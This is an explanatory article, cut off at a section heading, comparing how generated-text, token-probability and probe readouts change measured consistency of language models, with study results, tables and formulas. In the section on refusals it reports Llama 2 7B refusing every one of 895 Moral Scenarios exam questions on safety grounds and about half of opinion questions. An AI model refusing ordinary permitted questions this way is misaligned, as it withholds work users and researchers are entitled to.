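# How the way of reading a language model's answers changes its measured consistency

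## What a consistency test measures and the three ways to read an answer

In a consistency test, researchers ask a language model for the same fact in several forms and compare the results. They do this to learn what the model believes, in the sense of what it would answer however the question was phrased. To make the comparison, they need a readout, a procedure that turns the model's response to a question into an answer or a degree of belief. They can let the model write a reply and take the answer from the words. They can also skip the writing and compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of permitted answers. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. The same model can look consistent by one readout and inconsistent by another, even on the same questions.

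### Belief as a working term

Here, "belief" means a state of the model that would make it give compatible answers to equivalent questions. The term does not imply consciousness or understanding. If a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should name Canberra under any sensible rewording of the question, reject the statement that Canberra is not the capital, and pick Canberra from a list of cities regardless of their order. Tests usually reword the question, negate a statement, or reorder the options, and a model is consistent if its answers are compatible across these changes.

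Consistency is not correctness. A model that names Sydney every time is perfectly consistent and wrong.

Each test also catches a different fault. A model that answers "yes" to everything passes a rewording test and fails on negation. A model that always picks the first option looks stable until someone shuffles the list. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older example from Robinson and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave its highest probability to the letter A under both orderings of one list. Results on one test are also a poor guide to results on another. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested how well the answers of small models of the time fitted together. On one dataset they scored 85.6% for consistency with what a statement entails and 16.5% for the contrapositive (the step from "if P then Q" to "if not Q then not P"). Models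 have changed a great deal since, so the scores themselves are of historical interest, but a gap that wide is a good reason to ask which test supports any claim that a model is "consistent".

A model may fail a consistency test because it has no stable state about the matter, or because it has one that the readout distorts. A passed test can also mislead, if the readout could not have detected the change that the test made. Most of the dispute over which readout to trust is about how to tell these cases apart.

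### What the model computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce text, the software picks a token (either the most probable one or a random draw), adds it to the input and repeats the process. Between input and output, the model's layers compute a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Anyone who has the model's weights, which are the parameters learned in training, can record the hidden states as the model runs.

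A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and converse. The tuned model still continues a sequence of tokens, so software has to turn a conversation into one sequence. A chat template does this by wrapping each turn in special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones. A template usually ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

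The chat template determines where the reply begins, which affects small details of the readouts, such as spacing. According to *Chat Templates*, the manual of the common testing library LM Evaluation Harness, the default separator between "Answer:" and the answer changes from a space to an empty string when the tester turns the template on.

### Reading the written reply

In a generated-text readout, the researcher puts the question to the model, lets it write, and maps the words to an answer. The last step is hard because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem of the field.

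In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters how researchers match a model's replies to the answer options. They gave instruction-tuned models opinion-survey questions with lettered options and labelled 2,070 of the replies by hand. A simple search for an option letter classified 55% of test replies correctly. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model classified 35% correctly without examples, 72% with four examples, and 99% after fine-tuning on about a thousand labelled replies. A careless extraction method can therefore make a consistent model look inconsistent, and readers of any result based on generated text should ask how the researchers matched replies to options. Some replies didn't fit any single option because the model named two or declined to give an opinion. Wang and colleagues counted refusal as a separate answer.

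### Reading probabilities

Option scoring compares the probabilities of a fixed list of permitted answers and does not let the model write. Its commonest form is first-token scoring. The researcher lists the options with letters, applies the chat template, and computes the next-token probabilities at the scored position, normally the first token of the reply. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer. For a degree of belief, the researcher divides each letter's probability by the sum over all the letters:

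$$\tilde p(o) = \frac{p(o)}{\sum_{o'} p(o')}$$

*System1-Arena* (2026) is a recent example. A system message tells the model to reply with only the label of its answer, and the test compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer starts. For yes-or-no questions, it also counts the capitalised forms of the two words. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reasons in writing before it answers, so the test compares the probabilities after the reasoning.

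The division discards all probability outside the list. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example in which the correct letter ranks first among the four letters and earns the point, although the most probable next token overall is the word "Zygote". The option mass is the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens. Testers can often raise it with an answer stem, a few words placed at the start of the reply so that the next token should be the answer.

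Full-answer scoring uses the probability of the whole answer text. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a question $q$, that is

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so short answers have an advantage. The usual remedy takes the geometric mean per token:

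$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$$

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can reverse a ranking. An answer of five tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 0.03 and loses to a one-token answer with probability 0.2. After normalisation it wins, 0.5 to 0.2. EleutherAI, the non-profit group behind the testing library above, points out in *multiple choice normalization* that two models that give the same string the same probability get different per-token scores if they split it into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) also test a correction that subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely whatever the question.

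Qian and colleagues separate three ways of posing a question. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores each full answer as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists lettered options, and the model scores the letters. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the model scores their full texts. The cloze prompt has no list to reorder, so a perfect result on a reordering test would be meaningless for that format.

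Hugging Face compared three public implementations of MMLU, a four-option exam across 57 subjects, that score answers differently. Meta's LLaMA-65B got 0.636 when the test compared letter probabilities, 0.637 when the model had to produce the letter, and 0.488 when the test compared the probabilities of full answers. It scored higher than Falcon-40B under the first two methods but lower under the third. The implementations also worded their prompts slightly differently, so the scoring method may not account for the whole gap.

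P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model propose an answer, then showed it that answer with the question and asked for this judgment. The method is a form of option scoring with two options, but it works for open questions whose acceptable answers can't all be listed.

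Not every researcher can use all of these methods. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces hide the probabilities, so outsiders can read only the written text. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights.

### Reading hidden states

A linear probe starts from statements, or question-and-answer pairs, that the researcher already knows to be true or false. The researcher feeds each one to the model, records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

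$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out high for the true ones and low for the false ones. The fitted probe then gives a number for any new statement. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built their probe this way, training one for every layer and keeping the one that did best on held-out questions.

In this procedure, a classifier trained on the researcher's labels produces the number, and the model doesn't write or choose an answer. The number therefore depends on the training examples as well as on the model, and either may cause a strange result.

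### Measures of agreement

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which two readouts of the same model give different answers. Wang and colleagues computed it between first-token scoring and the written reply, averaging over ten orderings of each question's options. The next two measures instead compare a single readout's answers across different forms of the same question.

Answer entropy does this for one question at a time. If a share $p_k$ of the repetitions gives answer $k$, the entropy is

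$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

in bits. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) applies it to ten paraphrases of each question: seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give 1.16 bits, and ten identical answers give 0. The ceiling depends on the number of options. With two options 1 bit is the worst possible result. With five it is well short of the worst, which is about 2.3 bits, so averages over questions with different numbers of options need care.

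Some definitions of consistency depend on correctness. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines consistency as the probability that a model's predictions for two paraphrases are either both correct or both incorrect. If the model is right on 80% of the possible wordings of a question, its answers to two wordings drawn at random are consistent in this sense with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On a yes-or-no question, this is the same as giving the same answer twice. On an open question, two different wrong answers also count as consistent, such as Sydney and Melbourne for the capital of Australia.

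Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters and corrects for agreement by chance. The raters here are not people. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) they are five paraphrases of each prompt, and in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) they are repeated runs of one model. With $N$ questions, $n$ raters and $n_{ij}$ raters giving answer $j$ to question $i$, the formula, as *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) sets it out, is

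$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \quad P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \quad P_e = \sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\right)^2$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. It can be misleading when one answer dominates. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings each, and gives "no" twice on 94 of them and one "yes" and one "no" on the other 6. The wordings agree 94% of the time, but "no" makes up 97% of all answers, so $P_e$ is 0.942 and kappa is about −0.03. A low kappa on a lopsided set of questions may therefore reflect the questions more than the model.

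The last measure, AUC (also written AUROC), concerns truth more than agreement. It is the chance that a randomly drawn true answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Kadavath and colleagues point out that AUC does not measure calibration, which is whether answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Full-answer probability ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. Length normalisation ranked only 2 correctly, because it raised "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo". P(True) ranked 5 correctly, and the probe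 ranked all 8. But the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was 0.465, so anyone using it for yes-or-no judgements with a threshold of 0.5 would have concluded that the model took every candidate to be false.

### The capital of Australia, read three ways

The numbers in this example are invented. An instruction-tuned model gets the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with two options, Canberra and Sydney, first in one order and then in the other. The probabilities of the reply's first token are:

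| First token | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.06 (Canberra) | 0.05 (Sydney) |
| B | 0.03 (Sydney) | 0.04 (Canberra) |
| anything else | 0.01 | 0.01 |

First-token scoring ignores "Sure" and compares the probabilities of the two letters. It returns A both times, which means Canberra in the first order and Sydney in the second. Two different answers in two trials give an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options. When the probabilities of the two letters are rescaled to sum to 100%, the model's apparent confidence in Canberra is 67% in the first order and 44% in the second.

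The written reply begins with "Sure" and then names Canberra in both cases, so its entropy is 0 bits. The two readouts agree on the first order and disagree on the second, so the mismatch rate is 50%.

The letter probabilities give a hint about whether the model has a belief about which city is right. Averaged over the two orders, A has a probability of 0.055 and B 0.035, while Canberra has 0.05 and Sydney 0.04. The preference for Canberra, the right city, is half as large as the preference for the letter A, so the letter decides the answer whenever the two conflict. Both preferences are measured within the 9% of probability that falls on the letters, at a point where the model was about to write something else.

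A probe might return 0.95 for the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The statement contains no list of options to shuffle, so the probe passes the reordering test automatically. It can fail a negation test, however. If it returns 0.70 for "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", the two numbers add up to 1.65 when they should add up to 1. Both are above the threshold of 0.5, so the probe labels both the statement and its negation true.

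## The case for reading generated text

People who use a language model see its replies, not its hidden states or the probabilities it assigns to answer options. Supporters of the generated-text readout therefore argue that researchers should read those replies to learn what a model tells people. They also think instruction tuning has removed the old reason for scoring probabilities. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept that probability scoring suited base models such as GPT-3, whose free continuations were often too poor to interpret. A model tuned to converse can answer the question, and the probabilities at its first token may favour an option that it then does not choose.

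For several commercial models, the written reply is also the only output available. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with open models on exam questions in 91 languages. Because of this limit, they scored generated answers for every model. They concede that this may confuse a lack of knowledge with a failure to answer in the required format, but argue that a model needs to follow such instructions anyway to be of practical use. Some interfaces give partial access to token probabilities. OpenAI's returns only the twenty most probable tokens, according to Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) in *Survey Response Generation*, so an answer option outside the top twenty gets no score.

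### Six chat models, two readouts

*My Answer is C* (Wang et al., February 2024) measured how much first-token scoring differs from the written reply. It tested six chat models that are now several generations old: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, and the larger Mixtral. Each model answered 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set built from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answer options in ten different orders. It also answered the MMLU exam questions. The software always picked the most probable next token, so random sampling could not add to the differences.

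The researchers tried four instructions. The loosest told the model to select one of the listed options. The single-letter wording told it to give only a letter, and the letter-first wording told it to start its answer with a letter. The example wording repeated the loosest instruction and added a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C".

On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate between first-token scoring and written replies was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Stricter wording reduced the rate for every model except the newer Mistral. On MMLU, with the single-letter wording, it ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy differed much less between the two methods. Llama 2 7B got 41.0% right by its written replies and 34.9% by first-token scoring, a gap of about six points, even though the methods disagreed on about half the questions.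 Many of the disagreements were between two wrong answers or cancelled out in the average.

Llama 2 70B followed the other instructions well, but with the example wording, which included a dummy question with the answer C, first-token scoring returned C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% with the letter-first wording. The written replies were more evenly spread. When the researchers changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token answers and the written replies moved towards A and B, so the prompt affects written replies too.

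Wang and colleagues measured consistency by computing the entropy of each model's answers over the ten option orders, with lower entropy meaning more consistent answers. Each table cell gives the average in bits for first-token scoring, followed by the average for the written reply.

| Model | Loose wording | Single letter | Letter first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 / 0.41 | 0.94 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.44 |
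| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Mixtral | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the written reply was more consistent for five of the six models, all but Mixtral. That count is generous, because the older Mistral tied under two of the three wordings. The large gains were in the two smaller Llama models, and the 70-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing under a strict instruction. The table supports a narrower claim, that the written reply is much more consistent when a model tends not to begin with its answer and about as consistent otherwise.

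### Typos, scrambled words and extra options

*Look at the Text* (April 2024) tested that claim with more kinds of disturbance, using Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on MMLU questions. The researchers introduced typos, scrambled letters inside words, moved four words of the question out of order, or shuffled the options. To separate the effect of changes to the question's wording from the effect of option order, they made four altered versions of each question, ran each version with five option orders and kept the majority answer.

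The next table again gives entropy in bits for first-token scoring and then for the written reply.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Typos | Words out of order | Options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.32 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

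Shuffling the options reduced the consistency of both readouts more than any change to the question did. For the Llama and Gemma models, the written replies were more consistent than the other readout under every change. For Mistral, whose two readouts rarely disagreed, the written replies were as consistent or slightly less so. This may be partly because a written reply can vary in more ways, since the model can refuse or say that none of the options is right.

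A defender of first-token scoring could answer that the fault is a known one with a known repair. Models favour certain letters, and in 2023 Zheng and colleagues published PriDe, a method that separates a model's preference for a letter from its preference for the answer beside it. Wang and colleagues compared the written replies with first-token answers before and after this correction. Their measure of letter bias starts from the recall for each letter, $r_A$ to $r_D$: of the questions whose right answer stands at that letter, the share that the model gets right. The bias is the standard deviation of the four recalls around their mean $\bar r$:

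$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i \in \{A,B,C,D\}} (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

A model that always answers A has a recall of 1 for A and 0 for the rest, which gives a bias of about 0.43. A model with the same recall at every position has a bias of 0.

For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written replies had less letter bias than even the corrected first-token answers. They were also more accurate. Gemma got 50.8% right in its written replies and 30.2% by uncorrected first-token scoring. For Mistral, the correction improved the first-token answers, and the written replies had no advantage. This would be expected if the first token often comes before the model's answer, as when Gemma opens with "Answer:", which it usually does. Removing a letter preference cannot recover an answer the model has not yet given.

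The researchers also added "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to each list of options. For the Llama and Gemma models, the first-token answer changed on a large share of questions, up to nearly 70%, while the written answer changed much less. Mistral's answers changed on about a quarter of the questions with either way of reading them.

In the four models, the advantage of the written reply grew with the mismatch rate. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reading the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown. Four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters are weak evidence for a general rule, but the advice is suitably cautious because reading the text never did much worse and sometimes did far better.

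### Surveys with simulated respondents

Evidence from later models suggests that the problem does not fade as models improve, although larger Llama models had lower mismatch rates. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million survey responses with 10 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using 8 methods of getting an answer and 4 surveys of political attitudes in the United States and Germany. They presented each answer list in four versions, with or without option letters and in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement across the versions with Fleiss' kappa.

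In Ahnert and colleagues' experiment, each prompt described a person by traits such as age, party and religion, and the model had to predict that person's answer. They aim to simulate human respondents, and they leave open whether the results carry over to studies of the models' own views. They note that perfect agreement might be undesirable here, because a short description of a person does not determine how that person votes. The experiment can still show how much a readout's results change when the answer list is altered in a way that should make no difference.

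| Readout | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, vocabulary restricted to the options | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Probabilities after the stem "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Generated answer, restricted to the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Among the largest models, free text reached a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.27 for first-token probabilities. These averages exclude any setting in which more than 10% of the answers were invalid. Because the methods based on token probabilities produced more invalid answers than the others, the comparison may make first-token scoring look better than it is.

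Among the smallest models the order reverses, and first-token probabilities agree better than free text, though their agreement is still poor at 0.34. In the free-text method, the model writes a reply and then classifies it. A model with one to three billion parameters may do either step badly, and errors in both add up.

In restricted generation, the model fills in a short data form while the software blocks everything except the listed options. This method's consistency reached 0.74 in the largest models, almost the same as free text, and it needed far less computing time. Stable answers therefore did not depend on letting the model write freely. When the software also picks the most probable token at each step, the method is close to scoring the options after an answer stem. But the stem "My answer is" reached only 0.32, which suggests that the exact format around the answer matters a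 great deal.

### Refusals that look like consistency

A model that declines to answer in every option order has an entropy of 0 bits, the same as a model that names Canberra every time. This is a serious objection to the entropy figures in *My Answer is C*, because the models in that study refused often and each refusal counted as an answer. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions.

That model's written replies also had the lowest entropy in the comparison, 0.38 bits with the single-letter wording. If, for example, it refused exactly half the questions in all ten orders, those questions would have zero entropy and the other half would have to average 0.76 bits. On the questions it answered, it would then be less consistent than Llama 2 70B (0.51) and the newer Mistral (0.65) were in their written replies.

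*Look at the Text* contains an extreme case, in which Llama 2 7B had a letter bias of exactly zero on the MMLU subject Moral Scenarios. Wang and colleagues read the replies and found that the model had refused all 895 questions on safety grounds. Its recall was therefore 0 for every letter, and because the bias measure is the standard deviation of the four recalls, the model got the same score as one that answered without favoring any letter.

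Supporters of the text readout can reply that a refusal is real behaviour, and that a user who asks the same question will get the same refusal. This is a good reply when the test is meant to measure how the model behaves, but not when it is meant to measure what the model believes, since a refusal is compatible with any belief or none. A tester can solve most of this problem by reporting the refusal rate next to the entropy and recomputing the entropy on the answered questions alone.

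Refusals do not explain all of the advantage of reading generated text. Gemma 7B rarely gave an answer outside the listed options, yet when the options were shuffled, its written answers had an entropy of 0.56 bits, compared with 0.87 bits for its first tokens.

Refusal can also depend on the form of the question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, refused most open questions about poorly documented facts. This was reasonable, because it almost never answered them correctly. But when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, the model still gave judgements about the same kind of fact.

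### From words to answers

Errors in matching replies to options differ from model to model. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues tried a simple letter search that correctly classified 72.3% of the replies from Llama 2 13B but only 25.3% of those from Llama 2 7B. A tester who relied on it would have found a large difference between two models of the same family and could easily have attributed it to the models rather than to the search.

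Trained classifiers are less accurate on replies unlike those they were trained on. *Look at the Text* applied a classifier trained on opinion replies to exam replies. The classifier lost little accuracy in most conditions, but for Llama 2 with the extra options its accuracy fell to 87.5%, compared with 99.3% for a classifier trained on exam replies. That 12.5% error rate is higher than the 10.2% mismatch rate measured for Mistral, so a poor extractor alone could produce a mismatch of that size.

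Extraction errors can also hide inconsistency. An extractor with a systematic bias, such as assigning every unclear reply to the same option, makes an inconsistent model look consistent.

The readout also includes how the software picks tokens. Both Wang studies used the most probable token. When the researchers allowed random draws and increased the randomness (the "temperature"), the answers became less consistent, while refusals and mismatches became rarer. An entropy score for written replies therefore means little unless the tester states the temperature.

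### When a model rejects its own answer

The objections so far concern how researchers read one written reply. A deeper difficulty is that a researcher can either ask an open question or propose an answer and ask whether it is right, and the model's two replies can disagree. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 and then called "7+8=15" false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) calls the model the generator when it answers a question and the validator when it judges an answer. The paper introduced the term generator-validator consistency for the share of cases in which the two agree.

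A model that always says yes would pass a test that only asks whether its own answer is correct. Li and colleagues avoided this in two ways. In three of their six tasks, they asked the model for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and its judgement had to match the request. In the other three, the model chose between two texts in random order. Guessing scores about 50% in both designs. In June 2023, GPT-3.5 was consistent in 79.1% of cases, GPT-4 in 75.8%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, in 59.9%. GPT-4's score ranged from 95.3% on trivia questions to 52.0% on writing in the voice of an assigned persona.

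Some of these failures are not contradictions. In one example from the persona task, the model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical, then judged that a supporter of the amendment had probably written the text. The test counted this as an inconsistency, but the judgement was sound, and the model's mistake was failing to play its role.

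A model can even reject its own answer and still be coherent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to one final score of a basketball game and less than 0.1 to every other score. The score with 0.3 is its best answer to an open question. But if someone asks whether that score is right, the best answer is "no", because the model gives it a 0.7 probability of being wrong. A true-or-false check on the model's own answer can therefore count uncertainty as a contradiction. The trivia task avoids this problem because the model only has to prefer its answer to one alternative, which may be part of the reason GPT-4 scored so much higher there than on true-or-false arithmetic (75.6%).

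Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, identify another source of innocent disagreement. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right answers to a question about blocked blood flow to the heart. A good validator should accept both, but a good generator will nearly always write the common phrase. The authors work out what a coherent agent should do in such cases. The agent has a degree of belief $p_V(y)$ that answer $y$ is right. When it has to give a right answer, it writes $y$ with probability

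$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\, f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is the average chance that it picks $y$ when it takes $y$ to be right. When it has to give a wrong answer, it writes $y$ with probability

$$p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\, g(y)$$

where $g(y)$ is the same chance for an answer it takes to be wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot \frac{g(y)}{f(y)}$$

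If common phrases are equally common in right and wrong answers, the last fraction is about 1 and drops out. To compare what a model writes with what it accepts, one should then subtract the log-probability of the answer when the model is asked for a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues admit they cannot readily check whether the fraction is close to 1 in real models.

They tested this correction on fixed sets of right and wrong answers, along with a second one that takes less compute and subtracts the answer's log-probability without any prompt. For Gemma 2 9B asked for examples of a category, such as a kind of fruit, the correlation between writing and judging rose from 0.32 to 0.48 with the first correction and 0.50 with the second. On Python exercises with Gemma 4 31B, the first raised it from 0.34 to 0.39, and the second lowered it to 0.22. Common phrasing thus explains part of the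 gap, but much of it remains. An earlier paper, *RankAlign* (2025), had already moved from yes-or-no agreement to correlations of this kind, and reports 0.764 for the small Gemma 2 2B on questions such as what category a poodle belongs to.

Training can also narrow the gap. Li and colleagues collected the cases in which Alpaca-30B's written answers agreed with its judgements and trained it further on those alone, without correctness labels. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both the answers and the judgements improved.

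Newer models still write and judge differently. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If its two judgements are independent, it will contradict itself by accepting both a true and a false score for the same game about 10% of the time. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between writing and judging, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. These figures measure accuracy and do not show how often a model rejects its own answers.

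The same researchers also trained eight open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to recognise it. When the researchers then replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to the new answer on open questions but accepted both versions when asked to judge proposed answers. On such a fact, a tester will record one stable belief with open questions but two incompatible ones with yes-or-no questions.

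Davidson and colleagues found traces of this in commercial models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a given rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American singles chart. The models were worse at rejecting the song that held that rank in a nearby week than a random top-ten song, and the difference was largest for the weeks immediately before and after.

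## The case for reading token probabilities

A language model computes next-token probabilities however a researcher asks the question. People who favour reading these probabilities directly want to avoid the extra demands that a question adds. A question tests whether the model has the relevant knowledge, but also whether it understands the request and can put its knowledge into the required form. When the model fails, the researcher can't tell which of these caused the failure.

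*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates two ways to measure a model's predictions with a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can give the model those words and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the question. The probabilities would be identical if the model could report its own predictions perfectly, but nothing guarantees that it can.

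Developmental psychologists know that a test can hide what a child understands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the psychologists' term "task demands" for the parts of a test unrelated to the ability under study, and count free writing among them. Suppose a coat and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model might give a probability of 0.15 to the right price for the coat ($1.50), 0.10 to the tempting wrong one ($3), and 0.25 to some other number (these figures are invented). Its written answer is wrong, but comparing the two prices shows that it prefers the right one to the tempting one. The comparison also gives the model credit for an answer it would seldom write,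 so the result depends on which options the researcher lists.

### Asking about a sentence or scoring it

Hu and Levy tested six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. On each of four tasks, they compared measuring the models' probabilities directly with asking the models questions about language.

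| Task | Direct measurement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of 606 sentences | Probability of the actual last word | Which word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose the more plausible last word in 395 pairs | Probability of "arrow" and of "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is more likely? |
| Judge single sentences from 735 pairs | Probability of each sentence in the pair | Is this a good sentence of English, yes or no? |
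| Compare the two sentences in the same 735 pairs | Probability of each sentence in the pair | Which is the better sentence, 1 or 2? |

The last two tasks used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Comparing the two sentences in a pair cancels most of the influence of length and rare words. The researchers worded each question in three ways.

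In Hu and Levy's experiments, measuring probabilities directly nearly always did as well as asking the model questions, or better. The questions worked better when the model saw both sentences of a pair than when it judged them one at a time. To measure agreement between the methods, they took the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong alternatives for each item and correlated these differences across methods. The correlation generally weakened as the task shifted from predicting a word to comparing sentences, and as the question's wording departed from the direct measurement. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a question about language does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Linguists had used prompted answers to argue that GPT-3 and ChatGPT lacked such knowledge.

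Both methods in this comparison use probabilities. One scores the sentence itself, and the other asks the model to judge the sentence and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2". First-token scoring of exam letters is a form of the second method, so the study doesn't support reading letter probabilities instead of written replies.

The study also used prompts without worked examples, and it tested no chat models because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for them. In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese with one GPT-3.5 model, direct measurement was right on 60% of sentence comparisons, while asking the model questions was right on about 80%.

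Most of the study concerns knowledge of language. For word prediction, the direct probability is by definition the right answer, because it is what the model is supposed to report. For grammar, linguists have reasons to expect a well-formed sentence to be more probable than its ungrammatical counterpart. The archer sentences require some knowledge of the world, but only of which events are typical. None of the tasks involves judging whether a disputed or obscure claim is true. For such claims, probability is less closely linked to truth, because people write down misconceptions and leave obvious truths unsaid. The study's warning about failures also applies to factual questions, since a model can misunderstand those too. Its claim that the direct measurement shows what the model knows is harder to extend to them.

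### Larger models catch up with their own probabilities

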